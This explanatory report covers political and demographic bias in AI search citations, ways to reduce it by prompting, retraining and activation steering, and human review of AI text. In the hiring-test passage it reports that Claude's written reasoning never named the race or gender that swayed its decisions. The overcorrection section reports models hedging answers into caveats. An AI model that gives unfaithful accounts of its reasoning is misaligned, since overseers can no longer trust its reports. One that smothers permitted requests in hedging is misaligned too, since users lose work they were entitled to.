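| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Reuters received 22.8% of the OpenAI models' news citations, and AP received 12.2%. Perplexity's top 20 outlets received a smaller share of its citations than Google's top 20 did, but Perplexity has a higher Gini index because it cited many outlets only once or twice.

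Yang describes the citations as having a pronounced liberal bias. Most went to outlets in the centre, but left-leaning outlets received roughly 20 to 48 times as many as right-leaning ones, depending on the company. The ratings are based on links shared by Twitter users whose accounts researchers had matched to voter registrations. An outlet counts as left-leaning if mostly Democrats share its links, so the rating describes the outlet's audience, not the cited article. This method places the *New York Times* and CNN in the centre and PBS on the left, which many Americans would dispute.

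Most of the questions were not about politics, so a PBS page about whales would count as a left-leaning citation. Yang expected political questions to bring up more partisan sources but found no sign that they did, and concludes that the pattern comes mainly from the systems rather than the questions. The data can't fully support that conclusion because they show what the systems cited but not what was available to them. Yang also acknowledges that the study can't separate the model's choices from those of the search system.

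Yang also examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. Users tended to choose the longer answer. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the news sources had a significant effect on their choice. A small effect could exist, and many users may never have looked at the links. But if users don't favor answers with better sources, a company that trains its models on user ratings has little reason to expect the models to cite better sources.

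### Ordinary search engines as a comparison

Zhang and colleagues put the same 55,936 queries to six AI engines and to Google and Bing. The queries were from the summer of 2025 and mostly based on trending topics in the US. The AI engines gave an average of 4.3 links per answer, compared with 10.3 on the first page of ordinary results. Of all the websites in the study, 37% appeared only in the AI engines' answers.

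The AI engines spread their links slightly more evenly across websites than Google and Bing did. This is compatible with Yang's findings, which covered only news and included no ordinary search engine for comparison. The more even spread may partly reflect how few links some AI engines gave, since 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. Even if an engine uses a wide range of websites overall, each reader sees only a few of them.

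The researchers used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and found that all eight engines, including Google and Bing, leaned left on average. A left lean in an AI engine's citations is therefore weak evidence that the AI caused the lean.

The differences between AI engines are harder to interpret. Gemini drew 6.4% of its rated citations from the far left. Grok had the lowest share of politically neutral answers, at 16%, but the researchers counted an answer as neutral only if its sources averaged exactly 0. An answer that cites one centrist site can therefore count as neutral, while one that cites sites rated −4 and +3 does not.

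These political averages also leave out most websites. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which compares Google's AI Overviews with ordinary results for the same query, found ratings for only 18.7% of the websites in the AI references and 20.8% of those in the ordinary results. Wikipedia made up nearly a third of the rated links in the data Zhang and colleagues used, so its rating strongly affects the averages.

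NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as ordinary search results linked to them.

### Partisan sites that resemble local newspapers

Yang found that AI search engines cited few low-credibility sources on average, but that average can miss new websites that nobody has rated. A question about a local race may have few good sources, which makes it easier for a partisan site to be cited.

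NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells the ratings, tested seven chatbots on election questions. Its analysts published the results in *Politico* on 25 September 2026 as *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*. "Pink slime" is a nickname for partisan sites that look like local newspapers. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer described a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the text named only a partisan site as a source, although other links sometimes followed.

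ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, followed by Copilot and Perplexity (54.2% each), Claude (50%), Gemini (41.7%), Meta AI (37.5%) and Grok (29.2%). The percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot. With so few answers, the gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but most of the ranking between them could be due to chance. NewsGuard built the test around 12 partisan sites, six from each side, so the overall rate of 48.2% is not an estimate for election questions in general.

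The *Alaska Navigator* calls itself "independent news covering the Last Frontier", but Popular Information reports that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, publishes it. Popular Information also describes a *Navigator* article, published without a byline, about Republican Senator Dan Sullivan's efforts against fentanyl. A chatbot could summarise that article correctly and name the *Navigator*, and the reader would still not know that a political group had published it.

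On 30 October 2026, NPR reported finding a similar network on the Democratic side, described in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). NPR asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google 37 questions, and 19 of ChatGPT's answers cited the network. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

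The network's 37 sites were all set up on 15 September. They openly allowed AI companies' crawlers, and many of their articles were written as questions and answers. NPR couldn't find out who ran them. Counting websites would give 37 separate outlets, although they probably share one operator. Ownership can be concentrated even when citations look widely spread. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) measures both across 77 countries and seven AI systems.

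Gemini cited none of the sites in NPR's test, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. The sites didn't appear on Google's first page of results either. At least one had appeared there in early October, above the established election guide Ballotpedia, and Google said it had since acted against a breach of its rules. This suggests that a search system can remove such sites before they reach a model.

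NPR initially asked each question only once. But after OpenAI responded to the findings, NPR repeated one question five times, and ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* every time.

A single person can have a similar effect. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes a *Washington Post* test of the Ballot Brief, a site one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the election. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofits, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the *Post*'s second round of tests. An audit of sources can therefore go out of date within one election campaign.

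Some tests count poor source selection together with other faults, which makes their results hard to use here. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which 90% of election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". That figure doesn't show how many failed on source selection.

### What the engines could have cited

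A lean in citations means little without a baseline, which is the set of articles an engine could have cited. Suppose a housing charity finds that only a fifth of the articles in its AI-written briefings on rent caps come from right-leaning outlets. It manages to count the articles at each stage, leaving out the centrist ones:

| Stage | Left-leaning articles | Right-leaning articles | Right-leaning share |
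|---|---|---|---|
| Published on the subject | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| Open to the crawler | 450 | 150 | 25% |
| Returned in search results | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| Cited in briefings | 40 | 10 | 20% |

The citations lean strongly to the left compared with everything published, but not compared with what the model received, because it cited a quarter of the articles it received from each side. Most of the gap arose earlier, when right-leaning outlets in this example blocked the crawler or charged for access more often. Telling the model to choose fairly would not make those articles available. If the charity still wants more of them in its briefings, it would have to change the search system or pay for access.

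Licensing deals can also shape what an engine cites. By the time Yang's data were collected, OpenAI had agreements with several of the outlets its models cited most, including AP, the *Financial Times*, Axios, *Time* and *Le Monde*. Such deals can give an engine access to articles that others can't read, but Yang's figures can't show whether they caused the citations. The *New York Times*, which sued OpenAI in 2023, ranked fifth for Perplexity's models but was not in the top 20 outlets for OpenAI's. It was also outside the top 20 for Google's models, so the lawsuit is at best a partial explanation for its absence from OpenAI's list.

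How often each side's sites are cited also depends on how many articles they publish. In NewsGuard's audit, left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, a ratio of about three to one. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period. If they published three times as many relevant articles, an article from either side was about equally likely to be cited. If they published six times as many, a right-leaning article was more likely to be cited.

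A national survey can serve as another baseline. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined a public information service in Iceland and compared the audiences of the news outlets the service cited with the whole population. Of 153 citations to outlets in the survey, 57% went to those with right-leaning audiences, so the left lean in the American studies is not universal. In 287 answers, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. It is impossible to tell from the citations alone whether the search system failed to return RÚV's pages or the model didn't use them.

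### Approved lists and ownership labels

An approved list lets an engine cite only websites that someone has checked. It would probably have kept out the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, because a site only five weeks old is unlikely to be on an approved list. A list of banned sites works less well against such networks, since someone has to find each new site before banning it.

NewsGuard's own chatbot draws only on an approved list of about 12,000 sites that the company considers reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated. NewsGuard advertises the chatbot as free of sites posing as local news, the same problem its analysts reported in *Politico*. This commercial interest doesn't make the audit's counts wrong, but an organisation should look for independent tests before buying the ratings.

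Any list of approved sources gives up some coverage, and the Icelandic study describes the choice between such a list and open search as "a coverage-trust trade-off". A list of well-known newspapers may leave out a tenants' group with the only records of evictions on one estate, and the list may also have a political lean. A charity could keep open search and have a staff member check every source that isn't on its list.

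Labels show readers who is behind a source without removing it. NewsGuard (2026) extended its browser tool to ChatGPT and Gemini, where it shows a trust score beside each cited source and links to reports on the site's ownership and funding. But the tool's page in Mozilla's add-on store restricts it to personal use, so a charity can't simply install it on staff computers.

An organisation can write its own labels, for example "according to the *Alaska Navigator*, which the Republican-aligned group One Nation publishes". The label belongs in the sentence, because a reader may not read the list of links below the answer. If nobody can identify the owner, as with the *Beacon*, "owner unknown" is still a useful warning. It's unclear how much labels change what readers believe. The users in Yang's study did not favour answers with better news sources, but they may not have known which sources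 were better.

### Required sources, logs and opening the page

An organisation can also require certain types of source. For a briefing on a rent cap, it might ask for the text of the proposal, official housing figures, and one source each from tenants and landlords. This may help because GPT and Claude each left out types of source that the other cited in the Senate study. A campaign website is easier to judge than a campaign's imitation of a newspaper because the website is openly partisan. But a fixed quota can produce false balance if the model has to cite a weak source for one side, so the model should be allowed to report that it found nothing suitable.

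To find out where a lean begins, an organisation needs a citation log that records each answer's date, model, settings, question, searches, results, pages opened and final citations. With this log, the charity could fill in the last two rows of its table. Many products show users only the final links, although Zhang and colleagues note that some, such as Grok, have begun to disclose their search steps. An organisation buying a search tool should ask for the full log.

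Asking the same few questions every month and comparing the logs would also reveal changes like Claude's switch to the Ballot Brief. The logs should include follow-up questions, because *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) warns that sources may vary over a longer conversation, which audits of single questions miss.

Opening the cited page is the simplest check. Anyone who looked at the *Beacon*'s other stories could have seen that they were all about one candidate. Opening the page also shows whether it supports the claim. Yang describes an earlier study which found that, before Taiwan's 2024 election, many of Microsoft Copilot's citations to professional news outlets misrepresented the article or credited the wrong source.

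Checking the links doesn't show which sources the engine left out. For an important briefing, staff should also run an ordinary search, because about a quarter of the websites that Zhang and colleagues found appeared only in Google's or Bing's results.

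## Reducing bias by prompting, retraining and steering models

Approved lists and ownership labels change which sources reach a model or its readers, but not the model's own tendencies. Researchers have tried to change those by rewording the prompt, training the model further, and altering its internal calculations while it writes (steering). Anyone can reword a prompt, but retraining and steering normally require access to the model's internal numbers, so they suit developers and organisations that run an open model themselves.

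### Asking "could you be wrong?"

Psychologists can improve people's judgements by asking them to consider why they might be mistaken. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) tried this on ChatGPT-4o, starting with the word association task. ChatGPT assigned all seven home and family words to Sara and all seven career words to John, which would score 1, the maximum, on Bai and colleagues' scale. Hills then asked, "Could you be wrong?" ChatGPT replied that it had followed traditional gender roles, which might not be what the user wanted, and offered to revise the list.

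Hills ran the exchange more than ten times with similar results, and reports comparable results for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. But this is only a demonstration, because the published exchange ends with the offer and there is no second list to score. Hills also didn't ask the question after a balanced list, and ChatGPT might have replied that it could be wrong then too.

Asking "could you be wrong?" looks more useful for finding omissions. Hills asked ChatGPT about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people with more options often fail to choose or are less satisfied. ChatGPT described a famous experiment with jam but left out the evidence against the effect, although a review of 50 experiments had found an average effect of virtually zero. When asked if it could be wrong, it mentioned failed replications and critical reviews. A policy officer could ask the same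 question about a briefing with one more prompt, then check whatever comes up.

### Instructions to be fair

Sivakumar and colleagues measured whether debiasing prompts change a model's answers. Each sentence in their pronoun task named two occupations. The bias score is the gap between how often the model chose an occupation when the pronoun was male and when it was female, averaged over 40 occupations. An unbiased model would score 0. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

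| Prompt | Bias score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 | 94.9% |
| Debiasing instruction | 25.8 | 94.2% |
| Explanation of stereotypes | 29.0 | 94.0% |
| Second prompt to reduce stereotyping | 29.6 | 93.6% |
| Neutral placeholders, then the original words | 5.7 | 90.3% |
| False statement that most workers defy the stereotype | 9.3 | 96.0% |

The plain instruction helped slightly, but the two prompts that made the model reconsider its answer made the bias slightly worse. This suggests that asking "could you be wrong?" may not help either, although Sivakumar and colleagues didn't test that wording. The placeholders worked well here but left the pattern of bias almost unchanged in Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B. An organisation therefore can't assume that a prompt which works on one model will work on another.

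Instructions that work on a model in one task can also fail on the same model in another. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models CVs that differed only in the candidate's name, with one of four instructions against discrimination. With a simple prompt, the models invited Black and white candidates to interview at nearly the same rate. When they added details from Meta's careers page to the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. The gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash grew to between 6 and 9 points.

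Asking these commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Even a very specific instruction may not remove a model's bias. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models that were told to mark students' work without penalising grammar, spelling or informal language. Both still marked work down for its style, much as models told to ignore their preconceptions about publishers kept their preferences. The grading study suggests that such associations are too deeply ingrained for a prompt to override, but it tested only these two models.

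### Asking for both sides

Asking a model for several perspectives gives it a task, whereas telling it to "be fair" only names a goal. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) had five open models summarise the transcripts of 100 videos of US congressional proceedings. Some prompts were neutral, while others contained slanted phrases such as "systemic oppression" or "traditional American values". A larger model rated each summary's neutrality from 1 to 5.

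The slanted prompts cut the average rating from 4.24 to 1.72. The researchers then told the models to identify the policy, list the speakers' arguments for and against it, set aside the slant in the request, and summarise both sides. These instructions raised the average to 4.16, while retraining the models on preferred and rejected answers instead raised it to 3.98. Qwen3.5-9B scored higher with the instructions (4.86) than with retraining (3.08), but Ministral 3 14B scored higher with retraining (4.08) than with the instructions (3.20).

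This is good evidence that a structured prompt can undo a slant in the user's request, but weaker evidence that it can undo one that comes from the model, because the researchers wrote most of this slant into the request. They didn't test the list of arguments separately from the instruction to be neutral, and no human checked the ratings. The method requires only a longer prompt and reply, but it could produce false balance on a question of fact.

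### Adding swapped examples to the training data

Retraining tries to change what the model has learned, so users don't have to remember a special prompt. One method, counterfactual data augmentation, applies the idea of a swap test to the training text:

1. Collect sentences that mention men or women.
2. Swap the gendered words, so that "she missed the appointment" becomes "he missed the appointment".
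3. Train the model on the swapped sentences, usually together with the originals.

If the original sentences contain "she missed" 40 times and "he missed" 10 times, the combined set contains each 50 times. The model still keeps much of what it learned from its earlier, unbalanced text. Simple swaps also produce unnatural sentences, such as "he gave birth in March", and training on these can harm a model's language ability.

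Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, tried to limit this damage. They had a larger model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discarded the 30% that the smaller model found most ambiguous. The table shows the effect on GPT-2. The stereotype score is the percentage of test items on which the model preferred a stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage on which it preferred a meaningful text to a meaningless one.

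| Version of GPT-2 | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| Simple swaps | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Swaps rewritten with context | 56.1 | 75.3 |

Simple swaps removed nearly half of the excess above 50 but lowered language ability by almost 8 points. The rewritten examples reduced bias slightly more and lowered language ability by about 2 points. On three other tests of gender bias, GPT-2 did about as well with either kind of example, so the main benefit of rewriting was a smaller loss of language ability. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a current model might lose less.

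For this kind of retraining, an organisation needs an open model, suitable text and someone who can run it. In this study, the scores settled only after about 75 to 85 passes through the data. The researchers swapped only references to men and women. Swapping references to race could introduce the unusual phrases that distort template tests.

### Training on preferred and rejected answers

Preference training shows a model two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. A common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

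margin = β × [ln(new ÷ old probability of the preferred answer) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the rejected answer)]

Training adjusts the model's weights to increase this margin. The setting β, often 0.1, controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the original.

Suppose a prompt describes two preschools, one with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and asks who the good teacher is. The preferred answer is "not answerable" and the rejected one is "the male teacher". Training raises the probability of the preferred answer from 30% to 45% and lowers that of the rejected one from 60% to 40%. The margin is then 0.1 × [ln 1.5 − ln 0.67], or about 0.08, up from 0 before training. Each pair has less effect on training as its margin grows.

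In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) applied DPO to three open models, using 3,847 questions about gender from the bias benchmark BBQ. Each question has three possible answers, so it supplied two training pairs, each with the correct answer preferred over a wrong one. They then tested the models on other kinds of bias as well. Average accuracy rose by 14.5 points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Part of Mistral's gain came from answering in the required format more often.

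Some harm does not show up in the overall average or in the results for gender. On questions with too little information to answer, all three models became less accurate about physical appearance, and Llama also became less accurate about sexual orientation and disability. Accuracy on questions with enough information rose for every group, so the models may have become more likely to choose a person, which is a mistake when the information is missing.

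Multiple-choice training may not change how a model writes. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, instead trained Qwen3-14B on full answers to about 1,000 political prompts. They used reinforcement learning, scoring the model's own answers rather than using fixed pairs. For some prompts, they rewarded only helpfulness. For the others, a grader scored balance and helpfulness, and they multiplied the two scores, so an evasive answer earned little even if its wording was perfectly balanced.

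| Model | Balanced framing | Helpfulness | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |

The rise on Anthropic's test suggests that the training generalized, because that test's prompts differ substantially from the training prompts. Phan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader in training and GPT-5.5 for their own two measures, so the model can't have improved merely by fitting one grader. But they defined balance as the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, both written by Gemini. If Gemini's portrayal of the two sides is lopsided, the trained model will inherit that bias, and on a factual question the midpoint may be wrong.

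Preference training depends more on good examples than on large amounts of computing power. Panchagnula and colleagues ran all their experiments, including DPO, on a single Nvidia processor. Developers can also use existing datasets such as *GenderAlign* (2024), which has about 8,000 items on gender bias. When developers train a model before release, as Anthropic does with Claude's character training, every user gets the result without choosing it.

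### How steering works

As a model reads and writes, each of its layers represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Steering changes these numbers while the model is running and leaves its training as it was. The usual method has three steps:

1. Run the model on pairs of texts that differ in one property, such as positive and negative accounts of the same event.
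2. Average the activations for each group at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, or steering vector.
3. Add a multiple of that vector to the activations while the model writes.

As a formula:

new activation = old activation + λ × (average for positive texts − average for negative texts)

The strength, λ, can be negative. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (6, 5) for positive texts and (2, 5) for negative ones. The steering vector is the difference, (4, 0). With a strength of 0.5, an activation of (3, 7) becomes (5, 7), and the text should sound more positive. With a strength of 5, it becomes (23, 7), which is far from anything the model normally produces, and the text is likely to become incoherent.

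Adding the same vector to every text doesn't necessarily close a gap between groups. If the first number averages 2 for men and 6 for women, subtracting 2 from both leaves them 4 apart. Karvonen and Marks instead moved each activation to the midpoint between the groups:

new activation = old activation − (old activation · u − b) × u

Here u is the direction scaled to a length of 1, the dot product measures how far the activation lies along it, and b is the midpoint. In the example, u is (1, 0) and b is 4, so an activation of (7, 3) for a woman and one of (1, 3) for a man both become (4, 3). The second number, which may carry information about the person's experience, stays the same.

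In Karvonen and Marks' realistic hiring tests, this cut the gaps in four open models to below 2.5 points. The researchers found the directions using artificial examples, but the method also worked on real CVs where the only clue to race was a college affiliation. The method lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B.

### Steering generated text

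Steering can damage more in a summary than in a yes-or-no hiring decision. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries written by 13 open models, using 100 pairs of sample texts for each property they steered. The table shows the average sentiment of news summaries by the smallest Llama model, where 0 is neutral.

| Method | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 |
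| Prompt asking for a positive tone | 0.27 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 0.20 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.79 |

At strengths above 2, the models began to invent facts that suited the tone, such as positive events that were not in the article. At even higher strengths, they repeated the same words. Larger models withstood steering better, but prompting controlled them about as well as steering did and barely harmed the text. Moderate steering combined with a matching prompt gave the best results. The experiment shows that steering can change tone, but it did not measure whether steering makes summaries about men and women more alike.

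Direct evidence on bias in free text is limited. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) derived steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social bias, then applied them to short written answers. The share of correct answers rose by an average of 6.2 points over ten tasks, so some of the effect carried over to written answers. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) also reports that vectors from one bias dataset worked on other tasks and models. But *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector that helped on some inputs had no effect or the opposite effect on others.

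A steered model can also get a lower bias score while producing incoherent text. In *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025), a steered model completed "Women are not suitable for" with "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be", which removes the stereotype but makes no sense. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) scores political bias by counting keywords, a method that could rate such nonsense as neutral.

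Steering needs far less data than retraining and adds little computation, and an organisation can switch it off immediately. But it needs an engineer who can choose which layer to steer and how strongly. It also needs an open model, so someone using ChatGPT in a browser can't do it.

### Overcorrection

A mitigation overcorrects when it reverses a bias or makes the model avoid the subject. Sivakumar and colleagues saw a reversal when they strengthened their false statement to say that *all* workers in an occupation defied the stereotype. Llama's accuracy on sentences that matched the stereotype fell from 98% to 80%, below its accuracy on sentences that contradicted the stereotype.

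The hiring gaps may be another case, since they consistently favoured Black candidates and women. Karvonen and Marks suspected that language about diversity from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps remained when they removed it. Developers' earlier efforts to reduce discrimination could be the cause, though the study doesn't establish this. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) describes similar signs in fiction. One study it cites found that ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women in some stereotypically male fields, and another found that leading models often avoided giving an ambiguous character a gender.

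In political writing, overcorrection often means hedging. Phan and colleagues tested Claude models with Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness. The answers became more balanced, but they became less helpful at roughly the same rate. A test of balance alone would pass a model that answered a housing charity's request for the case for a rent cap with two paragraphs of caveats, as long as a landlords' association got the same.

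### Bias that moves into subtler wording

Lin and Li warn that reducing open prejudice may shift bias into subtler forms, which is consistent with the dialect tests. They also note that research on reducing these subtler forms is still limited.

Safety training could make implicit bias worse by teaching a model not to notice race. *Aligned but blind*, a 2025 study summarised by Paraschou and colleagues, compared versions of Llama 3 70B with and without safety training. When a text was ambiguous, the trained version often did not represent race in its early layers. Its safeguards against racial bias were probably not triggered as a result, so the biased association was not blocked.

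Removing loaded words similarly leaves bias that comes from the order of information. Phan and colleagues compare "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims" with a version that mentions the controversial claims first. Both versions report the same facts in nearly the same words, but each leaves the reader with the point it puts last. A model that consistently used one order for the left and the other for the right would pass any test that only counted words.

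## Editors and reviewers checking AI text

An editor might notice that a summary leaves the criticism until the end, which a test that counts words can't detect, so having a person read each draft is an obvious safeguard. People who check a draft against its sources find many faults. However, people who work from biased output tend to follow it, and one draft rarely shows whether the model treats groups differently.

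### 271 journalists and 2,709 answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to organise a human review of AI answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, so the journalists could check how it treated material they knew.

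In total, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions without being told which assistant had written them. They used five criteria:

- **Accuracy:** are the facts and direct quotations correct?
- **Sourcing:** do the sources support the claims?
- **Opinion and fact:** is it clear which is which, and whose opinion it is?
- **Editorialising:** does the answer add a judgement and attribute it to the broadcaster?
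- **Context:** does a non-expert get enough facts and viewpoints to understand the answer?

The journalists could rate an answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Staff at each broadcaster then checked that every significant issue had clear evidence.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. About 20% had significant problems with accuracy, and the four assistants scored similarly on this. They differed more on some of the other criteria:

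| Significant issues with | All | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Opinion and fact | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Editorialising | 6% | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% |

The editorialising figures cover only the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's content.

Without Gemini's answers, the overall rate of sourcing problems would fall from 31% to about 18%. Gemini often wrote phrases like "according to RTVE" and then linked to another publisher or gave no link. The EBU and BBC suspect that the request to use the broadcaster's reporting may have prompted this, so Gemini might do better on questions without that request.

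The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Some of that spread may come from some journalists being stricter than others, and the report gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed when rating the same answer. The journalists also didn't rate human-written articles on the same scale, so the 45% has no baseline. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

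The numbers are now old, since the answers date from May and June 2025, when the free version of ChatGPT used GPT-4o. The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, and the share of answers with a significant issue in its tests fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

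### The criteria as a checklist

The criteria are still useful even though the assistants have changed. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) breaks them down into specific faults, with examples from the study. An editor can turn those faults into questions about tone, framing and sources:

| | Question for the editor | A fault the journalists found |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Does any word add a judgement that the source doesn't make? | ChatGPT called Trump's tariff methods "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word |
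| Tone | Does the text sound more certain than the evidence allows? | ChatGPT declared in its own voice that Marine Le Pen's situation was a turning point in French politics |
| Framing | Is a fact missing that would change the reader's view? | ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events, but left out that researchers had examined only 29 of them in detail |
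| Framing | Is a relevant viewpoint missing? | Copilot cited an article about a radio debate and reported only one side |
| Framing | Is someone's opinion presented as fact? | Copilot stated a Czech politician's praise of NATO as fact |
| Sources | Does the cited page support the claim? | Perplexity wrote that the German news site Tagesschau describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian, which the cited page does not |
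| Sources | Does the source have a stake that the text doesn't mention? | Gemini answered a question about Putin's time in office using two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy |

The toolkit also counts false balance as a failure of context, so an editor shouldn't add a weak opposing view just to fill a gap.

An editor can answer the first question only by reading the source, because "flawed" might be a fair summary of what RTBF reported. The weather example also looks complete until someone opens the original report. Opening cited pages can catch such errors, but journalists in the study reported that working through a single answer could take several hours. Perplexity made checking harder by attaching 19 links to an answer about an earthquake in Myanmar and referring to only three in the text.

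If each check took two hours, a charity that produced 40 briefings a month would need 80 hours to check them all, or about two working weeks. Most organisations would therefore have to limit the full check to important documents or a random sample.

### Why one draft seldom reveals a bias

The checklist works less well on a case summary. Suppose an editor checks the harsher of the two summaries of Hale's file, the one that opens with her missed appointments. Every detail matches the file, and the summary contains no unsupported judgement and no opinion presented as fact. The editor might prefer kinder wording but has no clear error to correct.

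The same editor would probably approve the kinder summary, which opens with the appointments she kept. If the model tends to write this version for women and the harsher one for men, both summaries will pass, because the bias is in who gets which version and an editor can't see that from either one alone.

Some numbers show how little one draft can reveal. Suppose a biased model writes the harsher version for 60% of men and 40% of women with identical files, while a fair model writes it for 50% of each. An editor who thinks the model is equally likely to be biased or fair then sees a harsh summary about a man. The probability that the model is biased becomes:

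0.60 / (0.60 + 0.50) ≈ 55%

An editor who checks a single AI-written summary learns almost nothing about whether the model is biased. Reading more drafts helps, but each concerns a different person, so a run of harsh summaries about men could simply mean that those men had missed more appointments than the women. If several editors share the work, each sees only part of the pattern.

An editor can check a model for gender bias by having it summarize 100 files twice, once with the person described as male and once as female. Only the gender changes, so differences between people can't explain a gap in the results. A biased model might write harsh summaries for about 60 of the male versions and 40 of the female ones. A fair model would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 such tests.

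In the EBU study, Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT whether Trump was starting a trade war, and it replied that he had started one, mainly against Canada and Mexico. The Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity the same question, and it replied that he was, mainly against the European Union. A journalist who saw only one of these answers might not have questioned its emphasis. The answers came from different assistants, so they aren't evidence that the user's location caused the difference.

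The journalists also scored each answer separately, so their results show how often answers were faulty, but not whether the assistants favoured one group or political side over another.

### People who follow biased advice

Reviewers can also adopt a model's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates in 1,526 scenarios. The résumés were similar in quality and signalled race through names and group memberships. Some participants received no advice, while others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was either neutral or favoured candidates of a particular race.

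Wilson and colleagues found that people chose candidates of different races at about equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its picks about 90% of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could be swayed by them.

If people choose equally between two groups without advice, about half of their choices will match the AI's favoured group anyway, so the 90% figure means the advice changed roughly 40 choices in every 100. The candidates were similarly qualified, which gave people little reason to overrule the AI. People might resist more if it recommended a clearly weaker candidate. But shortlisting often involves close decisions, and the experiment shows that giving a person the final say doesn't protect candidates from the AI's bias in those cases.

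The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% when people first took an implicit association test, the reaction-time task that researchers adapted for language models. The test may have made people think about stereotypes before they chose. The reduction is small compared with the effect of the biased advice.

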